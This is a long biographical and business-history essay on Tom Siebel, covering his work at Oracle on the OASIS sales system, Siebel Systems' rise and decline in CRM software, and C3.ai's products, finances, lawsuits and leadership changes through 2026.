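# Tom Siebel: from Oracle and Siebel Systems to C3.ai

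## From the University of Illinois to Oracle

Thomas M. Siebel (born 1952) is an American businessman who has spent four decades selling software to large organisations. In 1993 he founded Siebel Systems, whose software kept track of companies' customers, and in 2009 he founded C3.ai (C3), which sells artificial intelligence software to industry and government. As of December 2026, he is C3's chairman and chief executive. He returned as chief executive in May (C3 AI, 2026).

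Siebel holds three degrees from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. *Thomas M. Siebel*, a profile from the university's Grainger College of Engineering, lists a bachelor's in history (1975), an MBA (1983) and a master's in computer science (1985). He spent part of the eight years between the first two degrees on an adventure, driving west in a pickup truck and working in Idaho, first on a cattle ranch and then laying sewer pipe at $7.50 an hour.

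Siebel has spoken most about his history degree. In a conversation recorded by the Hoover Institution in early 2026, he told Condoleezza Rice that he had concentrated on the history of science and technology, reading Aristotle, the ancient physician Galen and Thomas Kuhn, the twentieth-century historian of scientific revolutions. He said that any good guesses he later made about the next change in computing came from knowing the earlier ones. In computer science, he specialised in the theory of relational databases, which were Oracle's line of business.

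Siebel gives his MBA the least credit. When he spoke at Illinois in October 2024, he thanked the university for teaching him to read history, write, question things and persist, according to Adams (2024), in *I am very much a product of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign*. None of these is specific to business school. On the same visit, he told an audience that included students that when he finished at Illinois he had not known how to sell, market, keep accounts or hire, which are skills an MBA is supposed to cover.

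### Oracle in the 1980s

Tom Siebel has worked in enterprise software since he joined Oracle in 1984. Enterprise software is software that organisations buy to run functions such as sales, accounting or maintenance. A sale can take months, because the buyer is a committee and the program has to fit the organisation's existing machines and habits.

Oracle sold a relational database, a program that keeps information in tables and can combine them through the values they share. Ken Jacobs, who joined the company in 1981, gave an example in the Computer History Museum's *RDBMS Workshop* (2007), a group interview with early Oracle and IBM staff. He said Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, had designed the sample tables so that a salesman could ask for the employee who earned more than his manager. If each row in the employee table holds a name, a salary and the manager's staff number, the database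 can use that number to find the manager's row, compare the two salaries and return the names that qualify. The user writes the question in SQL, a query language developed by IBM researchers, and the database determines how to search for the answer. With older systems, a programmer often had to specify how to reach the data, so a new question could require a new program.

Siebel remembers joining Oracle as a calculated risk. He told Rice that the company had 20 or 30 people when he arrived and that relational databases did not yet exist as commercial products. His former colleagues' recollections don't fit this well. Oracle delivered its first database to the CIA in 1979. Jacobs was employee number 18 in 1981, and Mike Humphries, who joined in 1984, was number 130, at a company with about $12 million in sales. The headcount Siebel gives fits 1981 or 1982 better than the year the Grainger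 College of Engineering says he started. Joining a small firm that competed with IBM was still a gamble, but Oracle already had a product in its third version, and its revenue was doubling almost every year.

Humphries recalled that Ellison had set the doubling as an annual goal and that everything else followed from it, including the sales offices abroad, the resellers, and the consulting arm. Some of the consultants were so new that they took the same training class as the customers they would advise two weeks later. Humphries put sales at almost $700 million by the time he left in 1989. Jacobs added that Ellison had little patience for marketing and used to ask people who neither built nor sold the product what they did.

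Siebel nonetheless made his career in marketing, though he worked close to sales. He held several management posts and by 1988 was vice-president for direct marketing, which generally means reaching buyers by mail, telephone or advertisement without first sending a salesman. Oracle had a strong tradition of direct marketing. Anneke Seley, its twelfth employee, had designed its telephone sales operation, according to Social Media Today. Mail and telephone campaigns produce many names, most of them useless, and someone has to record which are worth a visit and who will make it. Oracle's sales force was growing so fast that notebooks and memory would soon have been inadequate for this.

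### OASIS

Sales force automation is software that records a company's sales prospects, contacts and deals and shares them among its salespeople. It automates mostly clerical work, and salespeople still do the persuading. CRM magazine's *CRM's Storied Past* describes it as bringing contacts, leads (possible buyers), opportunities (particular sales being pursued) and deals into one system. CRM Switch, a trade website, emphasizes that team members who used to keep private files now see the same customer information.

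Oracle's version was OASIS, the Oracle Automated Sales Information System. Siebel and his pre-sales technicians, who answered buyers' technical questions before a contract, began the project in September 1988, according to *The History of Siebel CRM*, an online timeline. Accounts of OASIS describe its origins more than its screens, so the following sale is invented to show how this type of software works.

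A hospital's computing manager calls Oracle after seeing an advertisement. The person who answers creates a contact record with her name, employer and telephone number, and a lead that notes the advertisement and the machine she wants the database to run on. He asks about budget and timing. She has $80,000 and must choose by March, so he turns the lead into an opportunity, gives it a 30 per cent chance and assigns it to the salesperson for her region. The salesperson reads the notes before he visits, so he does not repeat the questions. He books a technician for a demonstration, records that it went well and raises the chance to 70 per cent. His manager forecasts the quarter's sales by multiplying each sale's value by its chance and adding up the results, so this sale's share of the forecast rises from $24,000 to $56,000. When the hospital signs, the salesperson marks the deal as won, and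 the marketing department can see which advertisement paid for itself. If the salesperson had resigned in February, his successor would have found the whole history in the system.

OASIS may well have done less than this. Siebel's later company added opportunities and forecasting only in the second version of its first product, in December 1995, according to the timeline. The example still shows why managers tend to like such software more than salespeople do. The salesperson types in what he already knows, and much of the benefit goes to his manager, to marketing and to whoever takes over his customers.

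Credit for building OASIS is unsettled. The timeline credits Siebel and his technicians, and quotes Mei Lin Fung, then a business analyst at Oracle, who called the project the genesis of the industry that grew out of it. Fung's biography at Worth places her in a two-person "skunkworks" team, working outside the normal chain of command, that developed Oracle's prototype customer system. It names neither OASIS nor her partner. Both accounts could be true if Siebel sponsored the project and a pair of people wrote the first working model, as often happens at large companies, but a biography and a fan's timeline are weak evidence for deciding who did what.

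Fung has also been more critical of Oracle's sales work around 1990. She told Tweney, in *Oracle veteran reflects*, that she and her colleagues had widened one section of a pipe, sales, without widening the sections before and after it, and that it took her five to eight years to see this. She does not mention OASIS by name, but the remark fits what the Oracle veterans told the Computer History Museum about untrained consultants, an over-aggressive sales force and a database release with serious reliability problems. In 1991 the company came close to failing and had to sell a stake to a Japanese steelmaker to meet its payroll. Better records of potential buyers would not have helped with any of these problems, and could have made them worse by bringing in orders faster than Oracle could fulfil them.

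### Ellison's refusal

According to the best-known story about OASIS, Siebel proposed selling the system to other companies in about 1989, and Ellison refused because he saw no commercial potential in it. CRM Switch gives a short version, in which Siebel pushed Ellison to sell the internal sales application as a stand-alone product, but it names no witness. The story dates from after Siebel had shown that the market existed, and Ellison's side of it is missing. Siebel himself spread the blame more widely, telling Rice that every expert in the world had been sure no such market would ever appear.

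There is no strong reason to doubt that Siebel asked and that Ellison said no. Ellison's motive is less certain. Oracle was willing to sell applications, having launched its own financial software in 1987 or 1988 and manufacturing programs later. Humphries, who looked after the independent firms that built products on Oracle's database, remembered a "firestorm of anger" from them when the financial software was announced, because Oracle was now competing with them. The early applications also took several versions to work properly. Given these troubles, Ellison might have turned down another application even if he thought people would buy it. This is an inference, but it makes his refusal seem less shortsighted than the usual account does.

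According to *The History of Siebel CRM*, Siebel presented the OASIS system to the press in May 1990 and left Oracle the next month. The Grainger College of Engineering says he was at Oracle "through 1990", which could mean as late as December. CRM magazine and CRM Switch say he left in 1993 to found Siebel Systems, but that cannot be right, because he was running another company in the years between.

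### Gain Technology and the advice to founders

That company was Gain Technology, which made multimedia software. Pehong Chen, a computer scientist with a doctorate from Berkeley, had founded it with his doctoral adviser, Michael Harrison, and Siebel joined as chief executive. Siebel sold it to Sybase in 1992. The timeline dates the sale to June and other accounts date it to December, which may be because the deal was agreed in June and completed in December.

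Siebel's first sale of a company strengthened Sybase, one of the main rivals of his old employer, Oracle. Humphries recalled that while Oracle spent the mid-1980s trying to put another database company, Ingres, out of business, Sybase established itself with banks and brokers. According to the timeline, the sale laid "the financial foundation for Siebel Systems", but the timeline gives no sum, so it is unclear how much he personally earned.

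This history helps in assessing the advice Siebel now gives students. In the 2024 talk that Adams reported, he called it crazy to start a company straight out of university. He told students to work somewhere with bright people first, learn something in their field, and then found a company if they still wanted to. He offered himself as the example, saying he had joined a small startup, watched it grow from 20 people to a thousand, and learned from its mistakes and successes.

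His career follows the advice more closely than he let on. He spent about six years at Oracle, where he had plenty of mistakes to study, and about two years running a company that other people had started, before founding his own at 40. The starting figure of 20 is doubtful for the reasons already given, but the point holds even if it was 130.

Siebel's advice covers general skills such as selling, hiring and accounting. It doesn't mention that he also left Oracle with a specific product idea, which his own department had built and tried, and knew that the company best placed to sell it had decided not to. A student could spend six years at a well-run firm and learn every skill on his list without finding such an opportunity. It is also hard to pick a company like Oracle in advance. By Jacobs's account, Oracle doubled in ten of its first eleven years, and few employers grow that fast.

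Siebel said that if he had started a company when he left Illinois, it would probably have failed. One successful career can't establish that, and in the same talk he held up Bill Gates, who left Harvard to start Microsoft, as a model of what running a technology company demands. If the timeline is right about Gain, Siebel also funded his start with the proceeds from selling a company, whereas most people who take his advice and go to work for somebody else will have only their savings.

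## Siebel Systems and customer relationship management

In 1993 Siebel founded Siebel Systems with Patricia House, whom he had met at Oracle in 1986. House ran marketing. They started with $50,000 and some used furniture in East Palo Alto, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal. Siebel could have afforded better, since Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, put his share of the Gain Technology sale at almost $10 million. The first employees could take their pay in cash or stock, and Siebel said they all chose stock. Knowledge at Wharton reports that when the company went public, employees owned 85 per cent of it and Siebel owned the other 15. Those figures leave nothing for outside investors, but Andersen Consulting had taken 10 per cent in 1995, according to *Siebel Systems, Inc*, a company history written in late 2000.

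### From contact managers to CRM

About 400 firms were already selling software to salespeople in 1993. Most offered contact managers, such as Symantec's ACT!, which were essentially electronic address books with notes and reminders, built for one person. Sales force automation software, such as OASIS, serves a whole sales team. Siebel asked his engineers for a system that worked as well for 5,000 salespeople as for 50, handled several languages and currencies, and could be adapted to different industries.

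Customer relationship management (CRM) software combines sales, marketing and customer service records about each customer in one system. Suppose the invented hospital from the OASIS example has a serious database failure a year after its purchase, and its computing manager calls the support line. If the supplier has only sales force automation, the support engineer logs the fault in a separate system. The next day, a salesperson unaware of the fault calls the manager to offer more licences. With CRM, the engineer and the salesperson use the same record, so the salesperson sees the fault and waits to call until someone has fixed it.

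Siebel Systems gained much of this wider range by buying other companies. In 1998 it paid about $460 million in stock for Scopus Technology, which made software for customer service and call centres, and in 2000 it added Paragren, a marketing specialist. In its *Form 10-K* for 2004, an annual report to investors, the company defined CRM as "an integrated approach to identifying, acquiring and retaining customers" and insisted that it was a business strategy as well as software. This is partly true, because a shared record is useless if nobody keeps it up to date, but it also made the company buying the software partly responsible when a project failed.

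### Licences and consultants

The company shipped its first product, Siebel Sales Enterprise, in April 1995. A buyer paid once for a perpetual licence, often priced per user, and ran the program on its own computers. The second version cost $1,750 a user. Buyers also paid a percentage of the licence fee for maintenance, which covered support and updates. Licences had brought in about 94 per cent of all revenue by the time of Siebel Systems' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1996), the prospectus for its public share offering.

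Besides the licence, the buyer had to pay for hardware, customisation, training and links to its existing systems, and often had to reorganise how its salespeople worked. The time from first contact to a working system ranged from two months to two years. Siebel Systems left most of the installation work to consulting firms, which gave them a reason to recommend the software. Andersen Consulting was the most important of these firms. Its managing partner, George Shaheen, sat on the Siebel Systems board, and customers that had hired Andersen supplied 46 per cent of Siebel Systems' revenue in 1995.

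Several other early customers had ties to the company. Charles Schwab's brokerage supplied 23 per cent of the 1995 revenue, and Schwab was a director and shareholder. Informix, which supplied 20 per cent, made one of the databases that the software ran on. Montgomery Securities was one of the banks selling the shares. Young companies often sell first to people they know, but these ties make the early revenue weaker evidence of demand than it looks. By the end of May 1996, only 21 organisations had bought licences, all for trials or limited use. Siebel Systems warned investors that no customer had yet finished installing the product across its whole business.

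The same prospectus lists Oracle Sales Manager among the competitors. Oracle was therefore in the market by 1996, although Ellison had earlier turned OASIS down.

### Growth, and the claim of seven years

Siebel Systems went public in June 1996. The prospectus proposed a price of $13 to $15 a share, which at the midpoint valued a company with $8 million in annual sales at about $217 million. Sales then grew very quickly. The figures below for 1994 and 1995 come from the prospectus, and those for 1996 to 1999 come from *Siebel Systems, Inc*. Those for later years come from destinationCRM's *Siebel, Pivotal Report Financial Results* and *Siebel Gains Momentum in Q4*, and from eWeek.

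| Year | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 1994 | $50,000 |
| 1995 | $8 million |
| 1996 | $39 million |
| 1997 | $120 million |
| 1998 | $392 million |
| 1999 | $791 million |
| 2000 | $1.8 billion |
| 2001 | $2.05 billion |
| 2002 | $1.63 billion |
| 2003 | $1.35 billion |
| 2004 | $1.34 billion |

The jump in sales in 1998 came partly from Scopus. The company reported 89 per cent growth that year, which implies 1997 sales of about $207 million. That figure presumably includes Scopus's 1997 sales, added for comparison. Staff grew from 213 in 1996 to about 1,400 at the end of 1998 and 6,000 in late 2000.

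Siebel's official biographies, including those on the websites of MIT Technology Review and the World Economic Forum, say that Siebel Systems, founded in 1993, reached annual revenue of more than $2 billion "in less than seven years". The company's filings and results don't support this. It began operations in July 1993, so its seventh year ended in July 2000, and its revenue for the whole of 2000 was $1.8 billion. Revenue first passed $2 billion in 2001, the company's eighth full calendar year. The claim is correct only if the seven years are counted from April 1995, when the first product shipped, but the biographies count from 1993. STVP's *Tom Siebel*, a biography from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, accurately gives the $2 billion figure without the seven-year claim.

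Siebel Systems' peak share of the CRM market is usually given as 45 per cent, in 2002, but Computable reported that its share fell that year from 29 per cent to 23. The two sources probably measured different markets, since CRM can be defined narrowly or broadly. Either estimate would make Siebel Systems the largest supplier.

### Selling to the government after September 2001

Revenue had begun to fall by the third quarter of 2001, the quarter of the September 11 attacks. About a week after the attacks, Siebel enlisted former CIA and FBI employees to help adapt his software for tracking terrorists, according to Government Executive's *Siebel CEO outlines critical nature of information sharing* (2002). The product was on sale by November. Callaghan (2001), in *Siebel Drafts CRM For Security Duty*, called it a repackaging of the company's CRM applications. In Nextgov's *A fast track to information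 sharing* (2002), a company manager similarly called it a "natural derivation" of the main product.

The adaptation made some technical sense, because a CRM system collects what the sales, marketing and service departments each know about a customer. The security version was meant to collect what the FBI, the immigration service, local police and others each knew about a suspect, and to look for patterns. In his demonstration, Siebel showed a timeline of Mohamed Atta, the leader of the hijackers. By his account, the CIA knew Atta had met an Iraqi agent in Prague, the immigration service knew he had entered the country, the Treasury knew he had received $100,000, and the aviation authorities knew he had enrolled in a flying school. Siebel argued that an agency with all four facts might have raised the alarm.

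His first example undermines the argument, because the 9/11 Commission later concluded that the evidence did not support reports of a meeting between Atta and an Iraqi agent in Prague. Linked databases would have spread that report to every agency along with the true ones, and the links would not have shown which were true. Picking four records out of millions is also much easier when the hijacker's name is already known. Siebel was more candid about the cost, which he put at "billions" of dollars, and he said that connecting the immigration service's own databases would take at least 18 months.

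Siebel Systems marketed the software aggressively. It ran full-page advertisements in Washington publications asking "Who Are the Mohammed Attas of Tomorrow?", according to Mother Jones' *The Security Traders*. It also hired a lobbyist. Marc Racicot, a board member who also chaired the Republican National Committee, promoted the software privately to Tom Ridge, the White House's homeland security director. Siebel had given $500,000 to Republican congressional candidates in 2000.

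On 26 February 2002 Siebel testified before a House subcommittee that nobody in government was in charge of evaluating such products and that companies had to ring "any number of 100,000 doorbells in Washington". He called for a federal chief information officer to coordinate the agencies, according to Washington Technology's *Homeland security efforts lack coordination, industry heads say* (2002). The White House had already rejected that idea. The agencies' own information officers told the same hearing that political, cultural and regulatory barriers, not technology, were stopping them from sharing information. The company witnesses agreed but promoted their products anyway, Government Executive's *Cultural barriers, not technology, blamed for poor information sharing* (2002) reported. Siebel's proposal did at least address the problem the agencies described, though it would also have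 given his company a single office to sell to.

Singer (2002) reported in *Lockheed, Siebel Join to Target Federal IT Market* that the company formed an alliance in November 2002 with the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, whose staff would train to install the software. The annual report for 2004 still listed homeland security as one of 23 industry versions. Even if that version sold well, it did not stop the company's total revenue from falling.

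### Why sales fell

Siebel's own software gave him early warning of the slump. Computable reports that in February 2001 his staff's sales forecasts showed customers around the world freezing their technology budgets, and he cut costs and dismissed 800 people before he warned analysts. The forecasts also pointed to a recovery in the first quarter of 2002, which did not come. In the second quarter, licence revenue fell to $170 million from $287 million a year earlier, and the company announced more than 1,100 further layoffs, according to destinationCRM's *Siebel Wobbles*. The forecasts relied on salespeople's guesses, and in 2001 neither the salespeople nor their customers knew how long the slump would last.

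Siebel blamed the recession, and some analysts defended him. In destinationCRM's *Siebel Sees Sales Earning Drop Amid Restructuring*, Kevin Scott of AMR Research said it was unfair to compare the company's sales with the previous year's, because everyone's were down. But by Computable's figures, Siebel Systems' sales fell 22 per cent in 2002, while those of other business application suppliers fell 2 per cent. That comparison is a little harsh, because many of those suppliers had other products to rely on. Siebel Systems' loss of share within CRM is harder to excuse, because it was losing ground to rivals in the one market where it competed.

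Many customers complained that installing Siebel Systems' software was a nightmare, and 23 companies that its website presented as satisfied turned out to be less happy than it suggested. The company also had a stake in Satmetrix, the firm that ran its supposedly independent customer surveys. Many buyers did not recover their investment within two years, as they had expected to. The company's arrangement with consultants had helped it grow fast, but it probably made this problem worse, since the consultants who installed the software earned more when the job took longer.

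Some of the lost share went to SAP, a German company that sold CRM together with software for accounting and manufacturing. SAP's share rose from 12 to 15 per cent in 2002. Ellison, whose company also sold such suites, predicted that Siebel Systems would soon fail because it sold only CRM.

Salesforce, founded in 1999, was a different kind of rival. It ran the software on its own computers and rented it to customers over the internet, so they had nothing to install. At hypothetical prices of $1,750 per user for a perpetual licence and $50 per user a month for rental, a supplier with 100 users would receive $175,000 at once from licences but $15,000 in the first quarter from rentals, which would take almost three years to catch up. A public company that switches from licences to rentals first has to report a steep fall in sales to its investors. Renting suits customers better because it risks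 little money and is easy to stop.

Siebel anticipated the shift to rented software. His company's 1996 prospectus announced plans to offer monthly licences, and in 1999 the company launched Sales.com, a website with free information and services for salespeople. It spun off the site that December with $27 million from itself and venture capital firms. In SiliconANGLE's *C3 AI's Tom Siebel sees power and peril in AI's march* (2023), Siebel said that his company had invented cloud CRM at Sales.com and had the product running. He added that he had hired Marc Benioff, Salesforce's founder, at Oracle, and that Oracle had later let Benioff dominate the market.

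That account leaves out Tom Siebel's own part. Siebel Systems folded Sales.com back into itself in late 2000, saying that internet companies could no longer raise capital, and did not launch its rented product, CRM OnDemand, until October 2003. Oracle did not own the company in those three years. But Salesforce was too small to have caused most of the fall in Siebel Systems' revenue between 2001 and 2003. Its success better explains why Siebel Systems would have struggled to grow again.

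### The case over private remarks

The company also had trouble with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, over Regulation FD, which forbids companies to give important news to selected investors before the public. In November 2002 Siebel Systems paid $250,000 to settle a first case, without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC ordered it not to break the rule again.

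The second case concerned the chief financial officer, Kenneth Goldman. On 30 April 2003 he met one institutional investor privately and then attended an invitation-only dinner hosted by Morgan Stanley. The SEC's *Siebel Systems, Inc., Kenneth A. Goldman and Mark D. Hanson*, its 2004 announcement of the lawsuit, alleges that at both he described current business more positively than the company had in public. The investor switched from betting on a fall in the shares to betting on a rise, and the shares closed about 8 per cent higher the next day. The SEC sued the company, Goldman and Mark Hanson, who was responsible for compliance with the rule, but it did not sue Tom Siebel.

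In *S.E.C. v. Siebel Systems, Inc* (2005), Judge George Daniels of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed the case. The SEC had quoted isolated parts of the company's public statements, but Daniels read them in full and found that they already contained the substance of what Goldman said in private, according to FindLaw's *SEC Loses 'Fair Disclosure' Case Against Siebel Systems*. It was the first Regulation FD case to be contested in court, and the judge called the SEC's approach "overly aggressive", as the law firm WilmerHale's *Corporate and Securities Law Update* (2005) noted. The ruling cleared the company of the second set of charges but did not affect the 2002 settlement.

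### Handover and sale

Siebel stepped down as chief executive in May 2004 but stayed on as chairman. His successor, Mike Lawrie, came from IBM. In the last quarter of that year, revenue rose year on year for the first time after 13 quarters of decline, but the recovery did not last. Licence revenue fell from $126.8 million in the first quarter of 2004 to $75 million in the first quarter of 2005, according to the company's *Form 10-Q* (2005). In April 2005 the board replaced Lawrie with George Shaheen, the former head of Andersen Consulting.

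Oracle announced on 12 September 2005, eleven days after the court's ruling, that it would buy Siebel Systems for $5.85 billion (Nusca, 2016), more than four times Siebel's 2004 revenue. Sales of new licences were shrinking, but Siebel had thousands of large customers, many of which paid for maintenance every year, and in mid-2002 it had held $2 billion in cash and short-term investments. Oracle told staff it hoped Siebel's stockholders would approve the deal on 31 January 2006 and that it would close shortly afterwards. The merger took effect that month.

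## C3 and the market for enterprise AI

Siebel founded C3 in January 2009, three years after Oracle absorbed Siebel Systems, and initially funded it himself. The C stood for carbon and the 3 for "measure, mitigate and monetize". Companies were meant to use its software to count their greenhouse gas emissions, cut them and profit from the cuts. The profit depended largely on governments putting a price on carbon, and a bill to do that across the United States died in the Senate in 2010.

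C3 began selling to electricity and gas suppliers, which were installing meters that sent in readings over a network, and became C3 Energy in about 2012. In 2016 it renamed itself C3 IoT, after the "internet of things", meaning networked machines with sensors. Its software for utility meters could also handle other equipment, such as factory pumps, so the new name suited a wider range of buyers. It became C3.ai in 2019, by which time machine learning had replaced connected sensors as the fashionable selling point.

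C3's customer base changed more slowly than its name. Turck, a venture investor who analysed the company's accounts in 2020, found that utilities still supplied 67 per cent of revenue in fiscal 2018, well after the change to C3 IoT. By fiscal 2020 their share had fallen to 24 per cent, while that of oil and gas had risen from 1 per cent to 29 per cent. He also reported some "snark" in the industry about C3 changing direction every few years.

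Siebel's own account leaves out the changes. In his letter to investors in C3's *Prospectus* (2020), he wrote that the goal in January 2009 had been a general system for building applications on cloud computing, big data, connected sensors and AI, and he didn't mention carbon. His version has some merit, since every C3 product has had to gather readings from many sources and interpret them. But the letter is not a careful history. In it, Siebel repeats the inflated account of Siebel Systems' early growth, this time claiming $2 billion in revenue after only six years.

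### What C3 sells

Enterprise AI is C3's name for applications that use machine learning on an organisation's own data. A machine learning program derives its rules from past examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A common use is predictive maintenance, where the program uses sensor and repair records to estimate which parts will fail so that engineers can replace them first.

A hypothetical chemical plant has 200 pumps. It keeps temperature and vibration readings in one system, repair histories in another and its stock of spare parts in a third. The software links all three so that each pump has a single record. It then fits a model to several years of these records, which might show that vibration usually rose for some weeks before a bearing failed. From the latest readings, the model estimates that pump 114 has a 20 per cent chance of failing within a month.

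A failure would stop production and cost $400,000, while a planned repair costs $30,000. If the model gives the pump a 20 per cent chance of failing, the expected cost of waiting is $80,000, so the manager orders the repair. At 5 per cent, the expected cost would be $20,000 and he would leave the pump alone. The two options cost the same at 7.5 per cent. The decision depends on the model's percentage being roughly right, which is hard to achieve because pumps seldom fail and the model has few failures to learn from. If it often gives healthy pumps a 20 per cent chance of failing, the plant wastes $30,000 on each repair, and the engineers soon ignore its warnings.

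Much of the work in such a project is linking the records before any machine learning begins. Turck noted that people questioned how much of C3's work was AI and how much was ordinary software. The difference may not matter to a plant manager, but it mattered to investors because they were paying for AI.

C3 differs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train large language models on vast amounts of text to answer questions and write prose or code. The pump model is tiny by comparison and is trained on one company's records. When a C3 product needs a language model, for instance to let an engineer ask in plain English why pump 114 is on the list, it uses one that another company trained. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, C3 advertised its software as an "antidote to AI vendor lock-in". Using other companies' models spares C3 the enormous cost of training its own, but it also leaves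 C3 dependent on suppliers that can sell directly to the same customers.

### Build, fail, buy

Siebel bases his case for C3 on a pattern he has seen twice before, with databases in the 1980s and CRM in the 1990s. "History doesn't repeat itself, but it sure rhymes," he told Kahn (2020), in *Tom Siebel, CEO of C3.ai, discusses failure and the future*. In his account, large organisations that need AI applications try to build their own and fail, often several times. Then they dismiss the head of IT, "get serious" and buy from a specialist. He expects them to choose C3 because it has the longest head start.

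C3 made the need for enterprise AI look bigger than it was. The company put its market at $174 billion in 2020, but according to the breakdown in the *Prospectus*, only $18 billion of that was enterprise AI software. The rest was databases, development tools, business analytics and CRM, where other suppliers were well established.

To show that companies fail at building their own AI software, Siebel told Kahn that nine out of ten fail when they try to put AI software to work, but he gave no source for the figure. He also said that "virtually every one" of C3's customers had failed one to three times. Those customers are a poor sample, because a company that had built a working system had no reason to call C3. Many projects plausibly fail, but buying software doesn't prevent that, as many Siebel Systems customers found.

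The comparison with databases and CRM is stronger, since few companies today would write their own software for either. But Siebel Systems was the early leader in CRM, and Salesforce leads that market now. If enterprise AI follows the same pattern, an early start is worth less than Siebel suggests.

C3's rivals include Palantir, which builds large data systems for companies and governments, and the cloud divisions of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are C3's partners but also sell their own AI tools. Palantir's revenue grew from about $1.1 billion in 2020 to more than $4 billion in 2025, much of it from governments. C3's revenue was $389 million in fiscal 2025 and then fell. Organisations bought systems of this general kind, as Siebel had predicted, but mostly from other companies. Turck had warned in 2020 that C3 might not become the leader in any industry because it offered products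 for all of them.

C3 also had few customers for a company that had been selling for a decade. It had about 50 at the end of 2020, counting each department that bought separately as a customer. Three companies, Baker Hughes, Engie and Caterpillar, provided 44 per cent of its sales. Baker Hughes, an oil services company, accounted for a quarter of fiscal 2020 revenue. It also resold C3's software and owned 15 per cent of C3 before the flotation, much as Charles Schwab had been a customer, director and shareholder of Siebel Systems.

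Some of this concentration was deliberate. C3 pursued a few very large contracts, which averaged $12.1 million in fiscal 2020. According to Turck, each took five to nine months to close, followed by a paid trial. Siebel told Kahn that C3 was diversifying fast and hoped to sign at least 50 more customers within six months. But revenue had grown 71 per cent in fiscal 2020 mostly because of Baker Hughes, and by Turck's figures quarterly revenue had then stayed between $38.9 million and $41.6 million for over a year.

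### The flotation and Siebel's votes

C3 went public on the New York Stock Exchange in December 2020 under the symbol "AI". It sold 15.5 million shares at $42 each, raising $651 million before the banks' fees. Microsoft and an affiliate of Koch Industries, a C3 customer, agreed to buy another $150 million of shares at the same price. The shares closed at $92.49 on their first day and at $177.47 on 22 December.

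The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Siebel held almost all of the Class B shares, which carry 50. Suppose a founder has 10 Class B shares in a small company and outside investors have 190 Class A shares. The founder owns 5 per cent of the company but has 500 of the 690 votes, or 72 per cent, so the outsiders can't remove him from the board even if they all vote against him. He would lose his majority only if the company issued another 310 Class A shares, which would give the outsiders 500 votes as well.

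Siebel owned about a third of C3 after its flotation, and his shares gave him about 72 per cent of the votes. C3 has since diluted his control by issuing many more Class A shares, largely to pay its staff. In June 2026 it had 151.9 million Class A shares and 3.5 million Class B shares. The Class B shares were 2 per cent of the total but carried 54 per cent of the votes. Siebel owned most of them, and together with his Class A shares they still gave him a majority of the votes as of April 2025.

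C3 told investors it would not use the exemption that lets companies controlled by one person avoid some of the exchange's rules, such as the requirement that most directors be independent. That is a real concession, though C3's independent directors still need Siebel's votes to keep their seats.

### Forecasts and results

On the day C3 AI went public, Siebel told Kahn that cash flow should turn positive in three to four years, that is, by the end of 2024, and that profit margins should exceed 20 per cent in the long run. The figures below come from the *Prospectus* and C3 AI's results for fiscal 2026.

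| Fiscal year | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $91.6 million | $33.3 million |
| 2020 | $156.7 million | $69.4 million |
| 2025 | $389.1 million | $288.7 million |
| 2026 | $250.3 million | $470.4 million |

Sales grew by about 20 per cent a year between fiscal 2020 and 2025, a respectable rate, but losses grew faster. In fiscal 2026 C3 lost $1.88 for every dollar of revenue. Its operations used $41 million of cash in fiscal 2025 and $190 million in fiscal 2026, so the cash forecast was wrong. Siebel put no date on the 20 per cent margin, so nobody can yet prove that long-run forecast wrong.

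The loss was larger than the cash outflow mainly because C3 pays its staff partly in shares. In fiscal 2026 it recorded $264 million of share-based pay, more than its revenue. This expense uses no cash, and companies often ask investors to ignore it, but it reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company. Even without it, C3's operating loss was $218 million.

### Short sellers and lawsuits

In March 2022 shareholders sued C3 in a federal court in California, claiming it had misled them about the strength of its partnership with Baker Hughes. C3 had disclosed part of the problem before it sold them any shares. According to Turck's reading of the pre-flotation filing, the two companies had cut Baker Hughes's own fees from $39.5 million in fiscal 2020 to $27.2 million the next year, while Baker Hughes's commitment to resell C3's software rose from $11.5 million to $26.1 million. An attentive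 investor could have seen from the filing that the partnership now relied more on Baker Hughes finding other buyers, but not how well that would go.

Kerrisdale Capital, a short seller that stood to profit if C3's shares fell, made a more serious charge in April 2023. It wrote to C3's auditor alleging that the company used aggressive accounting to inflate its revenue and margins, and the shares fell by about a quarter in a day. C3 replied that Kerrisdale was trying to drive the price down for profit. Every short seller who publishes has that motive, and it doesn't settle whether the accounts were right. C3's annual report for fiscal 2026 is better evidence in its favor, because it marks no correction of errors in earlier accounts. This makes false figures less likely, but the accounts could still have been optimistic within the rules.

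Critics also pointed out that Siebel had sold shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars in the months after C3 went public. Founders commonly sell some of their holdings once they can, but Siebel did much better out of C3's shares than most people who bought them at the time.

### Illness, handover and return

Early in 2025 doctors diagnosed Siebel with an autoimmune disease that severely impaired his sight. C3 announced in July that it was looking for a new chief executive. Stephen Ehikian took over on 1 September, and Siebel remained as executive chairman. Ehikian had been acting head of the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's property and purchasing.

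C3's revenue had already fallen from $108.7 million in the quarter to April 2025 to about $70 million in the next one, Siebel's last full quarter in charge. In August he blamed a reorganisation of the sales force and his own illness, saying that his absence from sales negotiations had mattered more than he had expected. Shareholders sued again that month, alleging that C3 had hidden the effect of his health on the business. The case depends on what he knew before August. Even if he was candid, his explanation reflects badly on C3, because it means that a company with more than a thousand employees still needed its 72-year-old founder to close its deals.

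Ehikian did not reverse the decline. Revenue recovered slightly to $75.1 million in the quarter to October 2025, then fell to $53.3 million in the quarter to January, well below the $75.9 million analysts had expected (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (2026), C3 cut 26 per cent of its staff under a plan to save about $135 million a year.

Siebel returned as chief executive on 8 May 2026, and Ehikian stayed on as president. In C3 AI's announcement, Siebel said his vision was still impaired but improving and his health problems of 2025 were "largely resolved". He praised Ehikian for cutting costs and sharpening sales. Less than four weeks later, he called the sales performance of recent quarters "entirely unacceptable, to the point of surreal". The bigger of the two drops, from $108.7 million to about $70 million, had happened during his own earlier term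 as chief executive.

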